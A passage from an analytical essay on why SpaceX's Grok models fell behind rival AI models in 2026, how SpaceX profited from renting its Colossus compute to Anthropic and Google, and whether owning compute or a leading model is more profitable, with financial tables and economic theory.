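Grok is 25 points behind Google's best model and one point behind Haiku, a small, cheap version of Claude. It is also expensive for its performance. At its highest setting, Grok 4.7 appears to cost $7.77 per task on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 in October at $1.27 per task.

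In August, Grok had looked much stronger. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the version of the index then in use, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). It was also cheap, at $0.84 per task. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described Musk as back among AI's elite and quoted his prediction that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models".

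Grok 4.6's score fell from 61 to 31 because the tests changed, not because the model got worse, so the two scores can't be compared. A better comparison is its distance from the leader, which grew from 2 points in August to 27 in late October and more than 30 by mid-November, partly because competitors released better models. By mid-November, OpenAI had gone from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2, while SpaceX had released only Grok 4.7, which scores four points higher than Grok 4.6.

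The new tests also widened the gaps between models' scores. The best open-weight model, one anyone can download, was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index and 12 points behind on the new one. Grok may have fallen further behind in the same way. Its developers could have tuned it to the older public tests, deliberately or not, or it could be weaker at the scientific work that now counts for more. Either way, the near-tie in August probably overstated Grok's ability.

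Also in August, Musk told his engineers that they couldn't compete. He was evidently judging Grok by something other than this index, perhaps by its customers. By November, his view matched the index. Asked on November 10 whether the upcoming Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, he answered "Not as good" and called Opus a masterpiece, according to *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026).

Grok was further behind in customers than in test scores. Outside estimates from spring 2026 put its share of chatbot web traffic at about 3 percent. Downloads of its app fell from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April. In one survey, 0.174 percent of people said they paid for Grok.

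SpaceX's own count looks better. In March, 117 million people used Grok's AI features, about a fifth of the 550 million who used X or Grok that month, according to a summary on daily.dev. Both sets of figures can be right, because downloads count only new app installations, and many of SpaceX's users were already on X and could try Grok there without installing anything. Someone who occasionally asks Grok about a post counts as a monthly user but is unlikely to pay.

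Grok's usage has probably grown since the spring. Use by business customers tripled after the July release of Grok 4.5, and by late November SpaceX wanted to rent outside GPUs to serve Grok's users.

### What went wrong?

Grok 4 ranked first on the Intelligence Index when it came out in July 2025, slightly ahead of models from Google and OpenAI, Scientific American reported. A year later, Grok 4.5 came fourth with 54 points, 16 more than Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). Grok 4.3 was therefore more than 16 points behind the top three models.

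So Grok declined once before the summer of 2026 and again in the autumn, and the causes were not necessarily the same.

**Rebuilding** is the best-supported cause, at least for the autumn. Musk said in March that xAI was not built right the first time. In December he said his team had spent six to eight months rewriting from scratch its software for training and running models, with help from engineers who had worked on Starlink and the Starship rocket, as 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports. The work must have started between about April and June.

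The old system used JAX, a programming library from Google, and SGLang, an open-source program for running finished models. SpaceX replaced them with its own code in C and C++, languages that give programmers close control over the hardware. If the new code uses the GPUs more efficiently, they can do more training in the same time. But a rewrite doesn't make a model smarter by itself, and the engineers who work on it have less time to improve the model. New code also has new bugs, which can be hard to find when thousands of chips work on one calculation.

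Musk named the rewrite as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer than planned, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). By November 10, the model had finished pretraining, in which it learns from a huge amount of text, and had begun reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Musk said that its scores were improving but that it did not yet impress him. His team had also heavily revised the example answers used in training. He planned a limited release that week, followed by one or two weeks of polishing, but on December 6 the model still had no official release date, price or benchmark results, according to Schock.

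SpaceX had been much faster in the summer, with only five weeks between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. The slowdown came with the first model trained on the new software, so Musk's explanation is plausible. It is also convenient for him, because a delay caused by a rewrite should be temporary.

More than 50 researchers and engineers left the company between February and late May. Losing them must have hurt, because much of what is known about training large models is known only by people who have done it. But Grok improved faster just after they left than at any other time in 2026. The gains may have come partly from work they had already done, in which case the damage would show up in the autumn. Or Cursor's staff may have filled some of the gap.

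The departures also can't explain why Musk thought the company needed rebuilding as early as March, when many of those people were still there. Some of them probably left because of Grok's problems, though their leaving could still have made those problems worse.

One reason Grok fell behind was that it was weak at coding. Programmers are among the most valuable customers for AI, because they use a lot of it and their employers pay. An AI company with a weak coding model loses revenue, and its own engineers have a worse tool for building the next model. But by July, coding no longer looked like Grok's main weakness. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 scored 76 on a separate coding index when it ran in SpaceX's own coding program. That was about the same as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's program and just below Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's. Grok 4.5 also cost much less to run.

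SpaceX moved more engineers onto coding in the autumn, so it evidently still thought coding needed work. Weak coding probably explains a good part of why Grok had so few business customers in the spring, but it explains less of the gap in November, when Grok was behind on a broad set of tests.

Around the start of 2026, users of X got Grok to produce sexualized images of real people without their consent, including some of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Grok's downloads fell between January and April, which is consistent with the scandal driving people away. But the scandal also brought Grok a lot of attention in January, which may have raised that month's downloads above normal, and SpaceX's count of monthly users rose between December and March.

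The scandal probably did more damage among companies, which don't want to explain to their own customers why they use a chatbot known for such images. But there is little direct evidence of how many companies stayed away for this reason. The scandal didn't obviously affect Grok's scores in coding or science, except by taking up some of the staff's time.

**xAI had few business customers.** This explains Grok's low revenue better than its low scores, and it is partly a result of the other problems. But it can also make a model worse over time, because businesses give a developer difficult tasks, complaints when the model fails, and steady income to spend on training. xAI instead had X, which supplied plenty of posts and casual questions. In July, Peers sounded surprised in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that the company was releasing AI products of value to businesses.

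### Idle chips and the decision to rent

A shortage of chips, the usual reason AI developers fall behind, doesn't explain Grok's first decline. In 2025 xAI left more than half of Colossus idle, and Musk turned down the executives who urged him to rent out the unused part, according to 凤凰网's summary of the New York Times article.

Refusing was expensive. Suppose 100,000 GPUs stood idle, a little under half of the number at the site in 2026, and that xAI could have rented them out for $2.50 an hour, the middle of the range that was common at the end of 2024:

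100,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.50 ≈ $2.2 billion a year

That is about a third of the AI business's 2025 operating loss. The true figure may be lower because xAI was still adding chips during the year.

Grok had too few users to keep the chips busy, but xAI could in principle have used the idle ones for training. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, writes that SpaceX rented out Colossus because it could not make the site work for Grok, not because it had capacity to spare. Colossus had an aging network and several generations of Nvidia chips, whereas SpaceX's newer sites each use a single generation. SpaceX had also tried to link Colossus with two other sites more than 10 miles away.

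The farther apart GPUs are, the longer they spend waiting for each other during a training run. A signal takes about 80 millionths of a second to travel 10 miles through optical fiber, compared with about one millionth to cross a large building. These delays add up because the GPUs exchange data an enormous number of times, and old network equipment adds further delays.

The Times and Bloomberg accounts are compatible, because chips that are hard to use for training are also spare if Grok has too few users to need them. But Constantin goes a little too far in denying that there was any surplus, since xAI could have used the GPUs to run Grok if more people had wanted it.

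Anthropic asked in April 2026 and Musk finally agreed, with more reason to do so than in 2025. SpaceX filed for its stock market listing that month and would soon have to show investors revenue from an AI business that was losing billions. A single customer that wanted all of Colossus was also much simpler to serve than hundreds of small ones. It is unclear why he had refused before. He may have expected Grok to need the chips soon or not wanted to help competitors.

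Renting did not cause Grok's first decline, since Grok was already behind when Anthropic started renting from SpaceX. Grok's best results of the year came in the three months after that. 凤凰网 says the expansion of rentals has been affecting SpaceX's own AI projects. This is more plausible for the autumn, when SpaceX had rented out much of its capacity and was looking for more chips itself. Even then, Musk blamed the delay to Grok 4.8 partly on the rewrite, not on a lack of GPUs.

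### What has SpaceX cut?

SpaceX closed or shrank three AI projects between September and November 2026. The cuts can look like a move out of AI development and into renting out computing power, and Udinmwen's article presents them that way. It describes Musk sidelining Grok Imagine, the image and video generator, while the company earns its money from Anthropic and Google.

In September SpaceX shut down its AI companions, animated characters that talked with users in real time. One of them, Ani, would undress on request. Musk had promoted the project himself, but it did nothing to improve Grok's standing in coding or science, and it can't have helped the company's efforts to sell to businesses after a scandal over sexualized images.

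In the autumn SpaceX moved people off Digital Optimus, a joint project with Tesla to train Grok to work as an AI office employee. The team began by having the AI play the video games *Diablo* and *League of Legends* on its own, presumably as practice in operating a computer through its screen. The project did not meet Musk's expectations. According to 凤凰网, the Tesla engineers then went to work on Grok's core models and its coding, which suggests that SpaceX is still trying to catch up.

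SpaceX is also still pursuing the aim of Digital Optimus, since it wants to sell Grok Bot to companies as a virtual employee. According to Schock, Musk said in October that most requests to Grok Bot were simple and that an especially fast version of Grok 4.8 would answer them. If Musk is right, SpaceX could build a useful business on a model that is some way behind the best.

The breakup of the 60-person Grok Imagine team in November is more ambiguous. Making videos takes a lot of computing power, and SpaceX could use the freed GPUs for the core Grok models or rent them out. Mike Nicolls, the head of the division, cited only business priorities. Unlike the engineers from Digital Optimus, many of the Imagine staff lost their jobs, so SpaceX was cutting costs as well as moving staff to more important work.

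### Is 10 percent of the compute enough?

Musk's rough guess that about 10 percent of SpaceX's compute would go to training Grok sounds like a retreat. He gave the figure in August, when an analyst at the bank UBS asked how much of the capacity arriving in 2027 SpaceX would have to hold back for Grok. According to SpaceX's transcript, Musk said that people building financial models had to plug in some number, and offered "maybe 10%" and "something like that". He expected the share to fall over time.

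A falling share doesn't necessarily mean less training:

compute for training = total compute × share used for training

The table takes 10 percent of SpaceX's later capacity and compares it with the 0.4 gigawatts the company had in mid-2025. For the end of 2027, it uses the low, middle and high points of the 5 to 10 gigawatt range Musk mentioned.

| Date | Total compute | 10 percent for training | Compared with all compute in mid-2025 |
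|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2026 | 1.4 gigawatts | 0.14 gigawatts | 35% |
| End of 2026, forecast | 2 gigawatts | 0.2 gigawatts | 50% |
| End of 2027, low case | 5 gigawatts | 0.5 gigawatts | 125% |
| End of 2027, middle case | 7.5 gigawatts | 0.75 gigawatts | 188% |
| End of 2027, high case | 10 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt | 250% |

xAI used less than half of Colossus in 2025, and Colossus was most of what it had in the middle of that year. By the end of 2026, then, 10 percent would give Grok's training about as much power as xAI was using at its own sites for training and users together. That is between 100,000 and 143,000 GPUs, or roughly as many as Google rents. By the end of 2027, even the low case would give training more than the entire mid-2025 fleet. The real increase would be larger still, because newer chips do more work for each watt.

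Training could still shrink for a while. SpaceX hasn't published the share it used for training in mid-2026, but suppose it was 30 percent:

1.4 gigawatts × 30% = 0.42 gigawatts

If SpaceX had immediately cut training's share of its compute to 10 percent, training would have dropped to 0.14 gigawatts. Total compute would then have to reach 4.2 gigawatts for training to return to its earlier level. Under Musk's forecast, that would happen sometime in 2027, but the forecast is ambitious, and a construction delay would hurt Grok if SpaceX had already promised the chips to tenants.

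Whether Grok can catch up also depends on how much computing power its competitors have, and the 10 percent of its chips that SpaceX plans to use for training Grok looks small by comparison. Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX alone covered about 325,000 GPUs, which draw between 0.46 and 0.65 gigawatts. That is two to three times what Grok's training would get at the end of 2026, and SpaceX is only one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic uses much of its computing power to serve customers, so these figures don't directly compare the two companies' training. But a company that is behind usually has to train more than its competitors, or train better, to catch up.

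Under the 10 percent plan, SpaceX could therefore keep competing and probably train much larger models than before, but the plan is harder to reconcile with wanting to win above all else.

### Cursor and Grok 5

SpaceX's biggest commitment to catching up is its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a price equal to four years of rent from Anthropic at the original rate. SpaceX paid in shares, so it didn't use cash it could have spent on chips, but existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company.

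Grok lacked paying programmers and a record of which suggestions they accept, and Cursor supplies both. President Gwynne Shotwell told investors in August that SpaceX also looked forward to combining the two companies' engineering and sales teams. The companies were working together before the purchase closed and introduced Grok 4.5 jointly in July, as Peers reported. Grok's 16-point jump in that version is some evidence that the partnership helped, although SpaceX could have made much of the gain without it.

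SpaceX probably still wants to build a leading model, because Musk told Cursor's staff that their task was to help Grok catch up. Buying Cursor would not show this by itself, since a coding tool can run on other developers' models.

Grok 5 is the other main sign that SpaceX is still trying, and its schedule is the best reason to doubt that it will succeed soon:

| When Musk spoke | Expected release of Grok 5 |
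|---|---|
| Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| August 4, 2026 | Before the end of 2026 |
| November 10, 2026 | Perhaps two or three months later |

In November 2025 Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), twice as many as Grok 4. He also gave it about a 10 percent chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human ability across all kinds of mental work. According to 凤凰网, he said in April that seven models were being trained on Colossus II, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but did not say which would become Grok 5.

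SpaceX plans to give Grok all the data it has produced in about 25 years of building rockets and satellites. Musk told investors that this would make Grok by far the best engineer. Few competitors could get similar data, and it might well help Grok design an engine or find a fault in a satellite. The data is less obviously useful for the office work and ordinary programming that most business customers pay for.

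Size may not be enough either. A model with more parameters can learn more, but it takes more computation to train and usually costs more to run. Developers have also found ways to improve models without making them larger. In early December the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which runs its calculations through some layers repeatedly. It has 750 billion parameters but reportedly performs about as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion, according to 凤凰网. SpaceX's large training runs are a serious attempt to catch up, but if methods like this keep working, a competitor could match Grok 5 with a much smaller model.

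Musk predicted in November that Grok 5 would beat Claude Opus 5.5. A week later, Opus 5.5 ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so Grok 5 could beat it and still not lead.

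## Is it better to own the compute or the leading model?

Owning compute was more profitable than owning the leading model while chips were scarce in 2026, because developers with popular models had to pay high prices for them. A leading model brings in more revenue and creates the demand for chips, but its developer has to keep replacing it to stay ahead. Making the chips was better than either. Nvidia's profit in a single quarter was nearly twice the combined revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI segment.

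### Three answers

Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg in May that whoever controls the data center controls how people can use AI. Advisor Perspectives made a similar argument the same month. It said leasing out computers has much better margins than selling AI, and that Musk is better at building physical systems than software. It also quoted the analyst Ben Thompson, who thought xAI was "temperamentally and economically" unsuited to competing on models. On this view, compute is the scarce input, so its owners can raise their prices until they collect most of the profit.

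The case for owning the model is that demand for computing power depends on demand for models. Anthropic can pay SpaceX because companies pay for Claude. Without a popular model to run, a data center can sit idle, as more than half of Colossus did in 2025. PitchBook's research note *Anthropic* (2026) argues that the company's most durable advantage is the cost of switching to another supplier. A business that has built Claude into its software would have to change and retest that software to switch.

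Google owns both. It designs its own chips, runs its own data centers and builds Gemini, and it rents spare capacity to other developers. According to Roytburg, the main financial reason to own both is that developers without their own data centers pay the big cloud companies a margin of 30 percent or more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has started to move in this direction with Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure.

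### Complementary assets and scarcity rents

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why companies that invent something often earn less from it than others do. He argued that an invention needs what he called complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force or repair services, before it makes money. The inventor's share of the profit depends on how easily competitors can copy the invention and on who owns these assets.

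One of his examples was the CT scanner, which the British music and electronics company EMI brought to market in the early 1970s. Hospitals that bought one also needed training and technical support, and established makers of medical equipment were much better at providing them. Competitors developed their own scanners, and EMI left the business within about eight years.

Teece distinguished between generic assets, which work with many inventions, and specialized ones, which don't. Trucks are generic because they can carry almost anything, while the port cranes that container ships need are specialized. Inventors can safely rent generic assets because many suppliers compete to provide them. They should try to own a specialized asset they can't do without, if they can afford to, because its owner could otherwise demand a large share of the profit.

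The same GPU can run Claude, Gemini or Grok, which makes GPUs closer to general-purpose trucks than to specialized container ports. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily find another customer. By Teece's reasoning, a developer with a leading model should be able to rent its compute cheaply if there is enough available, but in 2026 there wasn't enough.

The theory of scarcity rents covers that case. In 1817 David Ricardo explained the rent of farmland by the shortage of good land. Farmers bid against each other for the best fields, and the landlord collects the difference between what a good field and a poor one can produce. Economists use the term scarcity rent for any payment above the cost of supplying an asset:

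scarcity rent = price − running costs − depreciation − a normal return on the money invested

Google pays SpaceX $11.46 per GPU-hour, while buying and running the GPU costs about $1.50 to $3.10 per hour before interest. Even after allowing for interest and a normal return, most of the price is a premium SpaceX can charge because computing power is scarce.

Unlike farmland, GPUs can be manufactured. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall called the extra income from machines a quasi-rent because it lasts only until new machines arrive.

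Together these theories predict that owners of compute will do well during a shortage. Once chips are plentiful, more of the profit should go to the developer of a leading model, provided competitors can't easily match it. If they can, developers will have to cut prices and customers will get most of the benefit.

### Who made money in 2026?

| | Quarter | Revenue | Profit or loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
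| Nvidia | To late October | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion (net income) | 56% |
| SpaceX's AI segment | To September | $7.56 billion | $0.43 billion (operating) | 6% |
| Anthropic | To September | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion (operating) | −3% |
| OpenAI | To September | $10.0 billion | about −$13.5 billion (operating) | about −135% |

The Nvidia figures are from a Xinhua report in November. Net income is calculated after interest and tax, so it isn't quite comparable with the operating figures, but adjusting for the difference wouldn't change the order. The argument that profit goes to whoever supplies the scarce input fits Nvidia much better than it fits the companies that buy its chips.

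Cloud companies can also be very profitable. In 2024, Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, earned operating income of $39.8 billion on revenue of $107.6 billion, a margin of 37 percent, according to Amazon's annual report. That is consistent with the margin of at least 30 percent that Roytburg described in May 2026, though the AWS figure is older. But AWS made much of that money from ordinary computing, storage and software, which customers find harder to replace than a rented GPU, so its margin is a poor guide to what renting out AI chips alone would earn.

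Google Cloud had a 14 percent margin in 2024. Alphabet reported the cost of developing its general AI models separately from the cloud unit's results. SpaceX includes the cost of developing Grok in its AI segment, so the segment's 6 percent margin is not directly comparable with either cloud unit's.

Operating income can make a rental business look too good because it excludes interest. In 2024 the neocloud CoreWeave had operating income of $324 million on revenue of $1.9 billion, or 17 percent, but it had borrowed heavily to buy its chips and its interest costs were $361 million. CoreWeave has grown a great deal since, so these amounts are out of date, but interest remains a major cost for any company that buys chips with borrowed money.

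Advisor Perspectives' claim that renting out computing power has better margins than selling AI was probably right for 2026, since SpaceX almost certainly made well over 6 percent on the rentals. But comparing the companies' adjusted margins exaggerates the difference. SpaceX's AI segment had an adjusted EBITDA margin of 66 percent in the third quarter, and Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent. SpaceX's figure leaves out the depreciation of its chips, while Anthropic's includes the supplier fees through which it pays for most of its chips.

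### Anthropic's one profitable quarter

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its only profit in the seven quarters it has disclosed, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The figures below come from its listing documents, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures.

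| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating income | −$1.67 billion | $0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |

The $974 million is Anthropic's operating income, which is what was left after it paid for compute, research and staff, including their pay in shares. It excludes interest, tax and changes in the value of the company's debts. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half, and about $72.4 billion of that came from convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out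 no cash. Operating income is therefore a much better measure of how the business is doing.

Anthropic's finances improved because its revenue grew faster than its compute costs. It spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Parekh writes that revenue grew 1,368 percent and compute costs grew 300 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Revenue from a successful model can evidently more than cover the cost of its compute.

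Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic earned more than $2 for every dollar it spent on compute. That was true in the second quarter, but in the third, compute costs rose again relative to revenue and the figure fell to $1.72.

Expensive short-term compute, most of it very likely from SpaceX, made up about half of Anthropic's roughly $9.8 billion compute bill. If that short-term compute had cost 12 percent less, Anthropic would have broken even. So by charging high prices, SpaceX probably captured the operating profit that Anthropic would otherwise have earned from its leading model that quarter, as the theory of scarcity rents predicts.

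But the loss also included $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion even at SpaceX's prices. Its adjusted operating income, which excludes these charges and stock-based pay, rose slightly to about $2.5 billion, although the margin fell from 19 to 15 percent.

### Why is OpenAI losing so much more?

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10.0 billion, almost 50 percent more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

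OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes stock-based compensation, which came to $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion. This is the figure to compare with Anthropic's operating loss of $0.57 billion, which also includes stock-based compensation.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full price of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company that keeps $20, and the developer spends another $60 on compute:

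| | Counting the full sale | Counting the developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's share | $20 | not counted |
| Compute | $60 | $60 |
| Profit | $20 | $20 |
| Margin | 20% | 25% |

The method changes revenue and margins but not profit in dollars, so it may explain some of the $7 billion gap in the companies' revenue but can't explain the gap of about $13 billion in their losses.

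OpenAI's revenue is growing faster than its costs in percentage terms, but its costs are so much larger that they still rose more in dollars. Between the second and third quarters, it added $3.3 billion of revenue and $4.1 billion of costs, or about $1.24 of cost for each extra dollar of revenue. Anthropic added a little over 90 cents of cost for each extra dollar, by its own adjusted measure.

Much of OpenAI's money goes to the owners of its compute. Its leaked 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, though some of this was probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales rather than payment for compute.

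The claim that customers' payments fund the rent is therefore only partly true. It fits Anthropic, whose operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, but OpenAI's investors are covering a large part of its compute bill. Anthropic also needs investors, mainly to expand, and raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

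### Does owning both solve the problem?

On paper, owning all its compute would have helped Anthropic in the third quarter. If its suppliers earned a 30 percent margin on the $9.8 billion it spent, they made about $2.9 billion. If Anthropic had kept that money, it would have had an operating profit of about $2.4 billion.

But it would first have had to buy the data centers, at around $30 billion per gigawatt. A supplier's margin partly compensates it for putting up that money and for the risk that the chips will sit idle. In MarketWatch's article, Seaport Research analyst Jay Goldberg thinks Anthropic has used its capital efficiently so far, but he expects its move toward controlling its own compute to test that efficiency.

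SpaceX is a good example of that risk. In 2025, xAI owned both a large data center, Colossus, and a model, Grok. xAI and X together lost $6.4 billion that year. xAI avoided paying a cloud company's margin on the chips at Colossus, but the saving was worth little when Grok used fewer than half of them.

Google owns both and has been more successful. Gemini is close to the best models, and Google has enough of its own products and cloud customers to keep its chips busy. Even so, it didn't have enough compute in 2026 and agreed to pay SpaceX almost $1 billion a month for more. Owning both seems to be the strongest position for a company that can fill its data centers, but it can still run short if demand grows faster than it can build.

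### How fast does each advantage fade?

Chips have held their value better than many people expected. The rent for an H100 fell sharply after 2023, but in October 2026 it was about the same as at the end of 2024. An owner who bought early has therefore had almost two years of fairly stable income from a chip that is no longer the best available.

Any particular level of AI ability loses its value much faster. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For a task that costs $10 today:

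cost after t months = $10 ÷ 13^(t/12)

| Months from now | Cost of the same result |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 |
| 3 | $5.27 |
| 6 | $2.77 |
| 12 | $0.77 |
| 24 | $0.06 |

At this rate the cost halves about every three months. A developer that stopped improving its model would soon face competitors offering the same ability at a much lower price. Its own costs would fall too, but it could keep the savings only as long as customers had no equally good alternative.

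This has affected chips less because some of the savings come from better software. If software doubles the work an existing GPU can do, each task becomes cheaper and the GPU becomes more useful. Its rent can avoid falling as long as demand for AI grows at least as fast as the amount of work the chips can do. If demand grew more slowly, the software improvements would create a surplus of chips.

Developers avoid the worst of the price decline by selling better models instead of the same one. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors price cuts and discounts had lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, its revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47. The effect was modest compared with a 13-fold fall in costs, probably because many customers moved to newer models and used them more.

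How long a lead lasts is harder to measure. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead halves every six to 12 months, so a 20-point lead would shrink to 5 to 10 points in a year. Grok's near-tie with the leaders in August lasted less than three months. But PitchBook argues that switching costs last longer than benchmark leads, so a developer could keep its customers for a while after losing first place.

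The evidence that Anthropic's customers would find it hard to leave is mixed. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. They were clearly satisfied, but that growth doesn't prove that switching would be hard. About 80 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses paying for what they used, and Kahn notes that many customers can cut back or leave at short notice. In June Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than two months of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

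OpenAI's recovery suggests that businesses are willing to try another supplier. Its president, Greg Brockman, said its business sales had doubled in the third quarter and made up more than half of revenue. If so, business sales provided at least three quarters of its revenue growth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, large price cuts and AI agents. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, about the same rate as OpenAI's.

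Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in quarterly revenue still widened, from $4.9 billion to $7.0 billion. OpenAI's new business customers may also have kept using Claude.

### Was SpaceX just lucky?

SpaceX's rental income may be weak evidence that owning compute is a good strategy, because the company didn't set out to rent it. xAI built Colossus for Grok and overestimated how much computing power Grok would need. 凤凰网 reports that Musk rented out the idle chips only when Anthropic asked, and by then there was a severe shortage. If chips had been plentiful that spring, the same decisions would have left SpaceX with a half-empty data center and no good customer for it.

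Advisor Perspectives replies that Musk's companies are unusually good at building quickly. It points to Starlink, the largest group of satellites ever built, and to Tesla's network of more than 75,000 charging stations. It also says nearly half the data centers planned in the United States for 2026 were facing delays or cancellations, mostly because of shortages of power and equipment. SpaceX had the first chips at its two Memphis sites running within about four months.

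The contract dates help show how much of SpaceX's rental income came from luck and how much from skill. Anthropic's original deal, at $1.25 billion a month, was mostly for chips SpaceX already had. Anthropic and Google are due to pay a total of about $4.0 billion a month from December 2026, so roughly 70 percent of that comes from later agreements. Some of the later fees may also be for chips SpaceX bought for Grok. But its capacity rose from 1.0 gigawatt in March to 1.7 in September, so after finding its first tenant, it must have built much of the capacity it was renting out by the autumn.

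SpaceX was lucky to have a large site available when Anthropic needed one, but it took skill to grow the business by delivering so much more computing power within months.

How much that skill is worth depends on the shortage. Using the earlier assumptions of 500,000 GPUs per gigawatt and running costs of 50 cents per GPU-hour, opening a fully rented gigawatt one month sooner brings in:

| Price per GPU-hour | Extra income after running costs |
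|---|---|
| $11.46 | $4.0 billion |
| $5.00 | $1.6 billion |
| $2.74 | $0.8 billion |

Speed would still be useful if prices fell to the bottom of that range, but SpaceX would earn about a fifth as much from each month it saved. Other companies can also learn from its methods, such as using existing buildings and generating power on site. SpaceX will probably keep its speed advantage but is less likely to keep earning so much from it.

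Moore also points out that one giant site in Memphis can't match AWS's worldwide network or its ability to meet different countries' laws. Governments and large companies choose data centers partly by location, energy costs and what happens if something fails. SpaceX does not need those customers as long as a few AI developers want all the computing capacity it can build, but without them it has fewer potential replacements if one of those developers leaves.

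### What analysts think it is worth

In *SpaceX Earnings*, Nicolas Owens of Morningstar (2026) called SpaceX's rapid construction and favorable rental terms a success story. He raised his estimate of a share's value from $62 to $70, but the shares were trading at about twice that. He didn't expect demand for compute to exceed supply forever, especially as companies built more, and he had become less optimistic about the long-term return on AI investments.

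Owens also thinks SpaceX has a competitive advantage, but mainly in rockets. Morningstar's *SPCX*, his longer company report, says that SpaceX's core strength is launching cargo cheaply and reliably, and that it launches more than 80 percent of the mass that reaches orbit. This doesn't directly contradict the claim that SpaceX builds data centers unusually well, but it suggests that he sees data centers as a less secure source of profit than launches.

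Ehsan reports that the bank Jefferies recommended the shares in November with a target of $210, three times Owens' estimate. Both figures cover the whole company, including Starlink and the rockets, so the difference isn't only about AI.

PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes values Anthropic at $1.42 trillion. He would lower that to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue failed to keep up, according to MarketWatch. That 11 percent cut seems small for a company that would have far more compute than its sales could pay for. Much of the spending would already be committed, and its customers could still leave.

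Investors haven't clearly favored either kind of company. SpaceX's valuation of $1.77 trillion at its listing was about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI was raising money at about 31 times, and Anthropic was aiming for about 21 times when it prepared to list. Anthropic counts more of its partners' sales as revenue, which lowers its multiple, so the gap doesn't show that investors thought less of its model. The SpaceX figure also includes businesses unrelated to AI.

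## What could end the rental income?

If SpaceX loses its rental income, the most likely cause is that its tenants find cheaper compute elsewhere. Anthropic and Google will soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice, and both have far more capacity on the way than they rent from SpaceX. So far, demand has grown fast enough to absorb all the capacity the industry builds. If that changes, SpaceX will collect lower rents while paying for the biggest expansion in its history. A court order against its gas turbines could cut off the income sooner, but that is much less likely.

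### Will Anthropic and Google leave?

Anthropic matters most because it is due to pay $3.1 billion of the roughly $4.0 billion a month that SpaceX expects from the two companies. It has several large alternatives to SpaceX. The Amazon and Google figures below come from Anthropic's May announcement of the SpaceX deal, and the Anthropic Direct figure comes from its October listing document.

| Source of Anthropic's compute | Size | Timing |
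|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
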